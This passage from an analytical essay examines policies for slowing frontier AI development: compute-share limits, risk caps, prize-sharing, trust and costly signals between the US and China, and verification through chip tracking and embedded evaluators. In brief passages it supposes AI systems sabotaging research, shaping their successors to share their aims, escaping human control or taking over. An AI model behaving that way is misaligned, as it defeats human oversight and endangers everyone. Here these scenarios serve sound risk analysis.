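Whether a law could sustain a slowdown depends largely on what it limits. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes letting the government block the deployment of models that pose unacceptable risks, which would not directly limit how fast a company develops them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but it is voluntary and doesn't mention speed. Using his model, Gan estimates that if all three developers raised the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, they would also raise the share for research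 on stronger models from 50% to 75%, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With a joint limit on research as well, the risk would fall to 4%.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out four options for a limit on speed. The group would start with the simplest.

The simplest joint slowdown is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models. Inspectors could check this without much preparation. Companies would keep earning revenue, but they might stockpile training data for later, and their engineers could still find ways to run models more efficiently.

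A longer-lasting option is to set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with the access of a trusted employee would check the shares, but they would have trouble telling safety research from capability research. The group therefore proposes that companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then be paying for work that also benefited its competitors. The group would start the safety share at about 5%, low enough that companies could do little harm even if they misused all of it. It would also ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, because otherwise a friendly customer could do some of the forbidden work for them.

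Alternatively, the government could limit companies to older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would have the greatest effect when AI systems were improving fastest. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims.

The group's preferred option is to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep it below, say, 1% a month. Companies would have a reason to choose safer methods as well as slower ones, and could speed up when the evidence showed it was safe. In the group's illustration, the cap would reduce the total risk from 75% to about 40%. Spread over three companies and 18 months, 40% is about 1% a month for each. If the cap also made the transition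 a year longer, though, the average would have to be nearer 0.6% to keep the total at 40%.

The AI Futures Project admits that a risk of 1% a month is enormous by aviation standards. It also expects companies to press the assessors for low estimates, and worries that a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Minimum shares of computing power are harder to abuse because a violation is easier to prove. But most of the extra time they provide would come early in the transition, when the group thinks extra time is least valuable.

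Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether monthly risk can stay under a cap if the delay is limited to twelve months. In his scenario, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows without safety research, so the research has to halve the danger almost six times. If a developer put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together would take about 17 of the 30 available months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

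If safety research is productive enough, a developer could begin with a period of only safety research and then follow its original schedule. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so after a year's delay, the developer would need only an eighth of its computing power for work that would originally have taken half. It could use the rest to make the system safer. Gan estimates that a policy of this kind could reduce the risk from 75% to 8%, while customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a government would have to set limits before it knew whether companies could meet them.

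China limits how long the United States can delay, because American law has no force there. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese companies learn much from American models' outputs and American algorithms, so an American slowdown would slow them too. After that year, the United States could speed up again. The government could therefore threaten to do so, which is the same threat that supports pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The group also hopes that China might follow the American example, since China wants to avoid a disaster too.

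A year may not be enough, though. In Gan's model, the best joint limit on research reduces the risk only to 47% if the delay is capped at twelve months, compared with 6% if the developers can take as long as they like. The AI Futures Project thinks a deal with China could gain years or even decades. The group's international plan, *AI 2040*, calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. The group knows that governments may well ignore it.

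They all favour aggressive pacing once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some would start now, while others think that would do little or no good. They agree that the government should already be testing the rules on a small scale, so that inspectors know what to do when the rules matter.

### Sharing the prize

Sharing the prize would weaken the third premise. Developers would lose less by falling behind, so they would have less reason to race. In RAND's model, the invented values gave a prisoner's dilemma when accelerating subtracted 10 from each country's payoff. If the winner had to transfer a little more than 20 to the loser, the gap between their payoffs would fall from 80 to less than 40. A country would then no longer gain by accelerating alone, and the game would become a stag hunt.

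Gan's figures show the same pattern. If the winner's prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, developers would put 8% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. If the prize were three quarters, they would race as hard as the model allows, and the risk would rise to 81%.

He also considers a more radical form of sharing, in which every developer publishes its capability research immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each developer's work would advance the whole industry and increase the danger. In his model, the developers would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group, without any rule on speed. But real companies would publish late or hold some results back, and foreign rivals could read what they published.

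Prize-sharing works only if someone can make the winner share. Companies could exchange shares before the race ends, and a court could enforce their claims as long as the winner still obeyed it. States have no such court, so a state that won a decisive advantage could keep everything, and its rivals already know this. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* tentatively suggests that the United States and China should develop AI together, so that neither could win alone. They would then not have to rely on a winner to share afterwards, but each would first have to give the other its best technology.

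### Threatening to destroy the lead

States could also threaten to act before anyone wins. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), whose proposal Fudenberg and Koh cite, outline how the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might keep the United States and China cooperating. This threat also challenges the fourth premise, since fear of an attack could hold a state to a limit that no court would enforce. It also answers the objection that punishment comes too late once somebody has won.

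In the earlier example with a prize worth ten times as much as pacing, cheating was worthwhile if the chance of winning was above 1.5%. Suppose a state that cheats would win 10% of the time if nobody interfered. For the threat to deter cheating, its rivals would have to prevent at least 85% of those wins, leaving aside the value of the data centres the state might lose. They would need to discover the cheating in time and be able to destroy the right equipment.

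The AI Futures Project's international plan includes a related idea called "mutually assured compute destruction". A long slowdown would leave large amounts of computing power unused for AI research. If the deal collapsed, both sides could turn it all to research at once and set off a faster race than the one they had stopped. Destroying the computing power would prevent that.

But the threat of sabotage might cause a war. A state can't always tell whether its rival has broken the agreement or is doing permitted safety research, and it may attack by mistake. If AI seemed likely to give one state a decisive advantage, the state that was falling behind would also have the motive for preventive war that Fearon describes. The threat also gives every state a reason to hide its data centres or build them underground, which would make it harder for a rival to destroy them or see whether they were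 still in use.

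## Trust: what each side believes the other will do

Most of these arrangements work only if each developer expects the others to keep to them. Part of the argument's fifth premise is that developers cannot trust each other enough for that. Trust here means the probability a developer assigns to its rival stopping once the rival sees that others have stopped.

### The security dilemma

States have long had this problem with weapons. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how the steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make other states less safe. A country that builds tanks to guard its border can also use them to cross it. Its neighbour can't be sure what the tanks are for, so it builds tanks too. Both countries end up poorer and no safer, even if neither wanted to attack.

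Jervis uses the prisoner's dilemma to work out when states will cooperate. They are more likely to do so when a state loses little by being exploited and gains little by exploiting others, and when both sides gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot if neither does. They are also more likely to cooperate when each expects the other to. The dilemma is milder if defence is easier than attack, and if defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. For example, a fortress worries a neighbour less than a tank does because a fortress can't move.

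Defensive AI is hard to tell from offensive AI. Axios reported that in April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. A government could use such a model to repair its own software or to break into another country's, and a foreign observer could not tell which from the model alone. It is less clear whether attack has the advantage over defense. A state that waits to see what its rival does may lose everything if a short lead brings lasting dominance, as Aschenbrenner expects, but waiting is fairly safe if leads fade quickly, as Arbel and Tokson argue.

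### Signals that a dishonest rival would not send

A state that wants to reassure another has to do something that a dishonest state would not. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) builds a theory of reassurance on such costly signals. The payoffs from the first worked example show how these signals work.

Suppose A thinks the hazard is 5% a year and wants to convince B that it will stop if B does. A developer that thought the hazard was only 2% would make the same promise, because it would want B to stop while it kept racing. If B believed the promise, an honest developer's payoff would rise from 100 to 200, and a dishonest one's from 143 to 229. B can believe A if A gives up something worth 90, because an honest developer would still come out 10 ahead, while a dishonest one would lose about 4. A sacrifice of 50 would not convince B, since both kinds of developer would make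 it, and a sacrifice of 110 would be too much even for an honest one.

That leaves a narrow range, which would disappear if exploiting the rival were worth more than cooperating with it. A signal works better if sending it hurts a dishonest developer more than an honest one. For example, a developer that cancelled an order for equipment it could use only to train its next model would lose little if it meant to stop and a lot if it meant to race.

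Kydd's main and more general result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy players are. He applies this to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men without asking for anything in return. Gorbachev also promised to withdraw river-crossing and assault-landing units from central Europe. A government planning an invasion would have needed those units far more than one planning to defend itself.

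Kydd's theory contradicts the offensive realists in international relations, who think that states have to assume the worst about each other and that even harmless states therefore end up in conflict. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested his model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

### A rival who may never stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how much trust two firms need. Each firm knows it would stop if its rival did, but thinks the rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it sees. Each firm again learns that its rival has stopped after a random lag.

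Take the earlier numbers, with a discount rate of r = 0.1 and a hazard of λ = 1, or 100% a year. A firm's profit rises at α = 0.5 with its own progress and falls at β = 0.25 with its rival's. Let the detection rate be ω = 0.5, which means an average lag of two years. Per unit of current profit, a firm can then expect:

- 10 if both firms stop now;
- 5.45 if its rival has stopped and it races until it hears the news;
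- 3.24 if it stops first and its rival follows on hearing the news;
- 1.18 if both race for ever;
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

Two firms that are willing to stop can coordinate either by stopping together on a date both expect or by one stopping first and hoping the other follows.

Stopping together is tempting to cheat on, even for a firm that wants the joint stop to succeed. It could race past the date until it heard that its rival had really stopped. If the rival is willing, waiting costs the firm 10 − 5.45 = 4.55, because the danger continues in the meantime. If the rival is crazy, waiting saves the firm 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44, because it avoids stopping alone. With trust p, a firm should therefore stop on the date if

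p × 4.55 > (1 − p) × 0.44

This is true when p is above about 9%.

A firm that stops first can't count on its rival to stop at the same time. If the rival is willing, stopping first gains 3.24 − 1.18, or about 2.07 before rounding, compared with racing for ever. If the rival is crazy, it again costs 0.44. So stopping first pays if

p × 2.07 > (1 − p) × 0.44

which requires p to be above about 17%.

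The next table gives a firm's expected payoff at three levels of trust. The "stop together" and "wait for news" columns assume that a willing rival stops now. The other two columns assume that the rival races until it hears that the firm has stopped.

| Trust | Stop together | Wait for news | Stop first | Race on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.20 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| 12% | 1.85 | 1.69 | 1.04 | 1.18 |
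| 25% | 3.06 | 2.25 | 1.37 | 1.18 |

At 5%, each firm would do slightly better with a joint stop than with an endless race, but better still by waiting for news. Both therefore wait, and no news comes. Neither would gain by stopping first either, so in every equilibrium both race until the disaster, even if both are willing to stop.

At 12%, each firm should stop now if it expects a willing rival to do the same, but race if it expects that rival to race until it hears news. Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria.

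At 25% trust, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm could do better by stopping first. The firms may still delay, since each would rather follow than lead. Fudenberg and Koh show that the chance of two willing firms racing forever is at most the squared ratio of the odds needed for stopping first to the actual odds, where odds are p/(1 − p). Here, that limit is 40% when trust is 25% and about 4% when trust is 50%.

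These thresholds are low because the race is worth so little when the hazard is 100% a year that a firm has little to lose by trusting the wrong rival. If we lower the hazard to 60% and keep the other numbers, the formulas imply that firms race in every equilibrium unless trust is above about 38%. So developers who think the danger is moderate need much more trust than those who think disaster is close.

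Trust also doesn't make the rival more willing to stop. If each firm independently has a 25% chance of being willing, the chance that both are is only about 6%. In all other cases, at least one firm never stops, and the disaster happens anyway.

### When faster news breaks a joint stop

People who worry about cheating usually want faster detection. In this model, faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also makes waiting for news cheaper, which makes it harder for the firms to stop together. The formulas give these thresholds for different lags:

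| Average lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5% |

Suppose the odds that a rival is willing to stop are 0.09, which is a trust of about 8%. If detection takes more than about 28 months on average (ω below 0.43), the firms can stop together, because waiting for confirmation would be too dangerous. If it takes between about seven and 28 months, each firm prefers to wait, so the firms race in every equilibrium. A stop becomes possible again only when the average falls below about seven months (ω above 1.79), because stopping first is then worthwhile.

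In this example, the firms need the most trust, about 12%, to stop in either way when the detection lag is about thirteen months. Cutting the lag from four years to one would therefore hurt firms that barely trust each other, while cutting it to one month would help them. If trust is below about 5%, the firms race in every equilibrium, even with instant detection.

Faster inspections do harm only when trust is low, and this result depends on the assumption that a firm that stops can never restart. It is therefore not a reason for governments to keep inspections slow. In the model, a firm's silence can only make its rival more suspicious. If firms could restart, a short halt could serve as a costly signal, so trust might grow over time.

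### The rival who thinks the risk is small

"Crazy" is an unfortunate name, because a sensible rival could behave the same way. In the example, a firm that thinks the hazard is below 50% a year will keep going even if the other firm stops. A rival that estimated the hazard at 40% would therefore keep racing without any ill will. The other firm should then treat trust as the probability that its rival's estimate is high enough for that rival to stop too.

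A sacrifice can show that a developer means what it says, but it doesn't make a sceptical rival think the technology is more dangerous. The rival needs evidence of the danger, such as a test it can repeat on its own models. It also needs a reason to believe the evidence, because a developer that is losing the race would benefit from frightening the leader into stopping. An accident might persuade a sceptic more effectively than any rival could, so "never stops" is too strong a description of most sceptics.

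Someone who thinks the danger is small may also suspect that a rival asking them to slow down for everyone's safety is trying to hold them back. Both governments have interpreted such a request this way.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about it. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and served no one's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* shows that the question also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American national security, so Guo was answering an accusation as well as a proposal.

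*Global Times*, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, went further and called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Its suspicion had some basis. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on exports of advanced AI technology to China, as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* points out. An American could see both as safety measures, since a larger lead gives the leader more time to be careful, but to Beijing, a plan in which everyone slows down and America stays ahead looks like a way to keep China behind.

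On the same Monday, President Trump called the fear of AI taking over a "hoax" in a call with Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that he said the United States had to beat China and that the critics were playing into the hands of people who didn't want AI to happen, which "could also be China". Trump suspected that calls for a slowdown helped China, while *Global Times* described them as an attempt to contain it.

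The two governments nevertheless agreed to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in late September, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump also said that the United States would not be putting on the brakes, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

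In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said the dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned against illusions about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the speech and noted that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

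Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the slightly broader Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on AI safety, but Bessent described nothing so broad.

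At the summit, Trump told the other leaders that superintelligence was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that they had to manage very carefully. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's statement in a July speech that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". But Xi was asking for wider access to AI, including open-source models, and countries could share the technology without slowing its development.

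### Whether either government would ever stop

Trump's statements are the best evidence that the United States would not stop. He rejects limits in general, not only those that China would ignore, and if he really thinks the danger is a hoax, he has no reason to want a joint stop. But Bessent's argument that America can't pause because China won't leaves open whether America would pause if China did. Altman has said that he discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Trump is sceptical of the danger and that some people around him might not be.

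The argument that China would never stop is based more on its industrial policy than on anything its leaders have refused to do. Its government treats AI as a source of economic growth and national power, and senior executives in its AI industry have generally not called for a slowdown, as Mint reported. But in an updated safety framework, its internet regulator stressed the need to monitor whether AI could advance beyond human control. *Global Times*, in the same editorial that attacked Amodei, warned that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. We can infer little from China's rejection of Amodei's proposal about how it would respond to an offer that bound both countries equally.

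Official statements are weak evidence of what a government would do. A government that would accept a joint slowdown might refuse one today in the hope of better terms, and one that would never slow down might praise cooperation to encourage its rival to slow down. Conduct should be better evidence, but the agreements so far require too little sacrifice to show what either side would do. Even a government that intended to keep racing would set up an incident channel, because it would want a warning if its rival lost control of an AI system.

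By Bayes' rule, such an agreement should change a rival's mind very little. Suppose Beijing sees a 10% chance that Washington would join a real stop. If a willing government would set up the channel 90% of the time and an unwilling one 80% of the time, seeing the channel set up raises Beijing's estimate only to about 11%. If a willing government would take a step that required real sacrifice 60% of the time and an unwilling one only 10% of the time, seeing that step would raise the estimate to 40%. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a two-year lag, stopping together is an equilibrium at 11%, but so is racing. At 40%, stopping first is worthwhile.

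Exchanging testing methods could do more than the incident channel, because it might change what each government thinks about the danger. If Chinese and American testers ran the same test on their own models and both saw something alarming, neither side would have to take the other's word for it.

Other American conduct has probably reduced trust. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures. A government would impose such rules whether it planned never to stop or feared that China would never stop. China can't tell which motive the United States has, and may respond by building its own chips faster, which would seem to confirm the American fear.

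The good relations between the two leaders may not help much either. In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that no problem would arise while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a slowdown might have to last much longer. In the same article, the consultant George Chen suggested that the two sides could build more trust by starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade. That may improve relations, but a government would trade farm goods whether or not it meant to slow down its AI companies.

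A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that both governments already understand that the technology is unsafe but race because they fear losing more than they fear the technology. It uses Tan's idea of a "suicide region" and concludes that "we cannot rely on trust". Trump's remarks don't fit this account well because he denies the danger. A government that denies the danger might change course if it saw better evidence, while one that knew the danger and raced anyway would be much harder to move. The two cases call for different remedies, but outsiders can't easily tell them apart.

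The United States is better placed than China to send a costly signal. The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are four to eight months ahead. If so, they could halt for two months and still lead. A government that cared only about winning would be unlikely to give up that much of its lead. A Chinese halt would be less convincing while China was behind, because it would not slow progress at the frontier and might only reflect a shortage of chips. But an American halt would reassure Beijing only if Beijing could verify that training had stopped.

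## Verification: what can be seen, and how soon

Washington would need to verify a Chinese halt too, and according to the fifth premise neither side could verify the other's halt soon enough. Whether that is true depends on what the developers have agreed to stop, because some parts of AI development are about as hard to hide as a power station, while others can be done on a laptop.

### What inspectors would have to find

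The most capable models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few factories and run in large data centres. A foreign government can find these data centres in satellite pictures and estimate how many chips each could hold from its power supply and cooling equipment. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing, because a data centre training a new model looks much like one serving customers. A limit on the number of chips is therefore easier to check than a limit on training.

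A finished model is a file that its developer can use internally for months, and outsiders may not learn how capable it is until it goes on sale. Fudenberg and Koh point out this gap between public and internal capabilities, citing a May 2026 pilot report in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. An agreement that covered only released products would miss internal systems, even if developers were using them to build the next generation.

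Research on algorithms is the hardest to see, because a better training method may start as an idea that a few researchers test on a few chips. Such a method also weakens every limit on computing power by letting developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that computations below a legal threshold could eventually become dangerous for this reason. They also expect some people to obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power, but think an agreement could still govern the most powerful models. That seems plausible for a slowdown of a few years, but over decades governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and inspectors would have to watch more and more ordinary computers.

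### Following the chips from the factory

Aarne and Petrie propose an international body that would keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and track chips from the factory onwards. Its staff would watch production on site, with perhaps one representative from each major bloc. National intelligence agencies would look for secret data centres, much as they now look for secret nuclear programmes. The United States already controls and monitors exports of advanced chips, but Aarne and Petrie cite press reports from 2024 that smugglers were evading the controls.

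Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. The hardware guarantees in the paper's title are meant to provide that information. Each AI chip would have a small extra processor in a tamper-resistant casing. This processor could prove certain facts about the chip's work to outsiders, such as that the chip had not been used in a training run above an agreed size. The owner would know what was being disclosed and could refuse to disclose it, though a refusal would make others suspicious.

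A state might try to corrupt these devices during production. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If a state had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. The chance would be below 10% with 100 altered devices and above 99% with 5,000. Random checks are therefore good at catching cheating that needs many chips, such as secretly training a large model, but poor at stopping theft, because a single altered device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

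A state could also evade the scheme by stockpiling older chips in a secret data centre, since almost none of the world's AI chips would have the extra processor when the scheme began. Or it could claim that some newer chips had been lost in transit. For lost chips, Aarne and Petrie propose that each chip should need a regularly renewed licence to operate. Governments could then refuse to renew the licences of the missing chips, and anyone who had really lost them would have no reason to object.

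In April 2025 this was still a proposal. Chips already had commercial security features, but designers had not built those features to withstand a determined government. Rival states would also fear hidden weaknesses in each other's designs. To address that, they could design the device together, or each bloc could supply its own processor and the chip would lock whenever the two disagreed. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could spread fairly quickly, but that very high assurance would take longer. The tools still seemed to be missing in 2026, since the "Pacing the Frontier" petition calls for an international effort to develop them.

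### Evaluators inside the companies

Counting chips would not reveal how capable an unreleased model is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an "embedded evaluator" such as METR, an outside organisation that follows a company's internal research and can report on a system before its release. Several developers have promised to admit such evaluators. The evaluators could test unreleased models, see how the company divides its computing power and talk to its staff. This needs no new hardware, so it could begin long before the chip scheme was ready.

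A company could still hide a project from its evaluator, but many employees would have to keep the secret, including those who later left for a rival. The arrangement is more promising between companies in one country than between states. The Chinese government would have little reason to believe an American evaluator, and neither China nor the United States would want the other's evaluators inside its most advanced laboratories.

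### How late is too late

Evaluators and inspectors only have to detect cheating early enough that a developer wouldn't benefit from it. Fudenberg and Koh work out how early that is for two firms that keep their progress in step with safety because a breach by either would lead the other to race.

They assume that a firm deploys each system a fixed time L after building it. Until deployment, the rival can't see the system, and it neither earns profits nor endangers anyone. A firm that starts racing in secret therefore builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, where g is the speed at which safety advances and 1 is the speed of racing. The rival then races too, but it can never close the gap because both firms are moving at full speed.

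Take the earlier numbers, with α = 2 for the growth in profits from a firm's own progress, β = 1 for the damage from its rival's, a discount rate of r = 3 and g = 0.5. Let the hazard be 0.75 whenever capability is ahead of safety. Pacing forever is again worth 0.4 per unit of current profit. The value of racing in secret has two parts:

- While the rival still paces, the income loses value at a rate of 3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.25.
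- Once the rival races too, it loses value at a rate of 2.75, but the secret lead has made the profits larger by a factor of e^(0.5L).

Adding up the income from both parts gives

value of secret racing = 0.444 − 0.081 × e^(−2.25L)

If the rival could react at once, racing would be worth only 0.364, and the firm would keep to the agreement. If the rival never found out, racing would be worth 0.444, and the firm would cheat. Cheating and keeping to the agreement are equally good when L is about 0.27. At that lag, the cheating firm ends up with profits 14% higher than in a level race for as long as both firms survive.

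The formulas give these limits for other hazards:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

So detection speed decides the outcome only when the hazard is in the middle of the range. When the hazard is low, the firms would rather race even if they could see everything. When it is high enough, a firm would keep pacing even if its rival's cheating stayed hidden for years, because it would not want to add to the danger by racing too. Faster safety work also lengthens the detection lag that firms can tolerate. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the longest tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.75 would roughly triple, to 0.83.

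The unit of time is arbitrary. If firms discount the future at 10% a year, one unit is thirty years and the longest tolerable lag, 0.27, is eight years. But the hazard would be only 2.5% a year, and a firm's own progress would raise its profits by less than 7% a year, which seems slow for AI. If everything in the model happened ten times as fast, including the discounting, the hazard would be 25% a year and the longest tolerable lag would be a little under ten months. A developer could plausibly keep a system to itself for that long.

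Even this may be too generous, because the hidden system in the model does nothing until the firm deploys it. A real developer could use the system to speed up its own research and build a larger lead, so its rivals would have to find out about it sooner. But a system that could escape human control might be dangerous before its release, which should deter a developer that understood the risk. A short lag also doesn't guarantee restraint, since it is an equilibrium for both firms to race, whatever the lag.

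In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news could spoil a joint stop between firms that barely trusted each other. Here the firms are already keeping the agreement, so detecting cheating sooner only makes it less attractive.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how long cheating can stay hidden. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972, and it came into force in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

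Within about two years of signing the treaty, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on biological weapons. The programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The American government suspected an illegal weapons programme, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The West learned the true scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the treaty came into force. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

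The equipment was part of the problem, because a factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Inspectors checking on AI development would face the same difficulty with a data centre that can either train models or serve customers. In the Soviet case, outsiders saw an alarming accident ten years before they had proof of a weapons programme. A government that detected an unexplained data centre might likewise spend years arguing about what it was for.

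Still, the long deception did not shift the balance of power much. The United States had given up its own biological weapons before the treaty, partly because it thought they added little to its nuclear arsenal.

### When inspection shows too much

Governments negotiated for years over a draft that would have added inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this kind of problem explains much of the history of arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the state they inspect becomes easier to attack or overtake.

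In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other can monitor it. The chance of detecting an attempt has to be high enough to deter it. This required chance depends on the speed of arming, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attempt costs 1 and gains the state 40 if it succeeds. Keeping the agreement is worth up to 10 more than letting it collapse. The state loses this 10 whether the other side detects the attempt or the attempt succeeds, because success reveals the new weapon to everyone.

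If an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, its expected gain is 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3. To deter it, the chance of losing the 10 has to be at least 30%, which requires about a 22% chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If arming is twice as fast, with a 20% chance of success, the expected gain rises to 7 and the required chance of detection to about 63%. (This leaves out discounting within a period.)

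Suppose that any inspection with more than a 50% chance of catching a cheat would also reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack. The two states could then agree to a treaty on the slower kind of weapon, but not on the faster kind. If inspections revealed only cheating, the states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

The trade-off can defeat an agreement even when nobody is cheating. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because it thought the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on arms would have required, because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit the building of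 large warships, which each could check through its own spies.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when a weapon is small, can be made quickly in many places, or resembles something civilian. They contrast making nuclear material, which takes a few large plants, with turning that material into weapons, which a state could do quickly at any of its military bases. AI data centres are more like the large plants, and research on algorithms is more like assembling weapons at the bases.

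Inspection can also expose other secrets kept in the same place. An inspector can count hulls at a shipyard without learning how to build a better ship, but one who reads a developer's training code might learn what a rival needs to catch up. An inspector who can copy the model itself doesn't need the code. Closer inspection of a leading laboratory therefore increases the risk that it will lose its lead.

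Aarne and Petrie's devices could ease this trade-off by proving that a developer had kept to a limit without revealing its methods. Between companies, an evaluator could similarly report only whether an unreleased system was within the agreed limit. Both arrangements depend on the other side believing a short answer without seeing the evidence, so it is important that the device's design be independent and widely trusted.

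### What rivals do with the knowledge

Information about a rival can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster. If μ is large, capability affects the score more than cutting back on safety does. The teams' enmity ranges from 0, if they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

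For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both cases, the teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, even their own. When everything is public, a team with a comfortable lead can be careful, but one that is only just ahead cuts safety to stay in front. The second row shows that when the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, it can be safer for them to know each other's capability than for each to know only its own.

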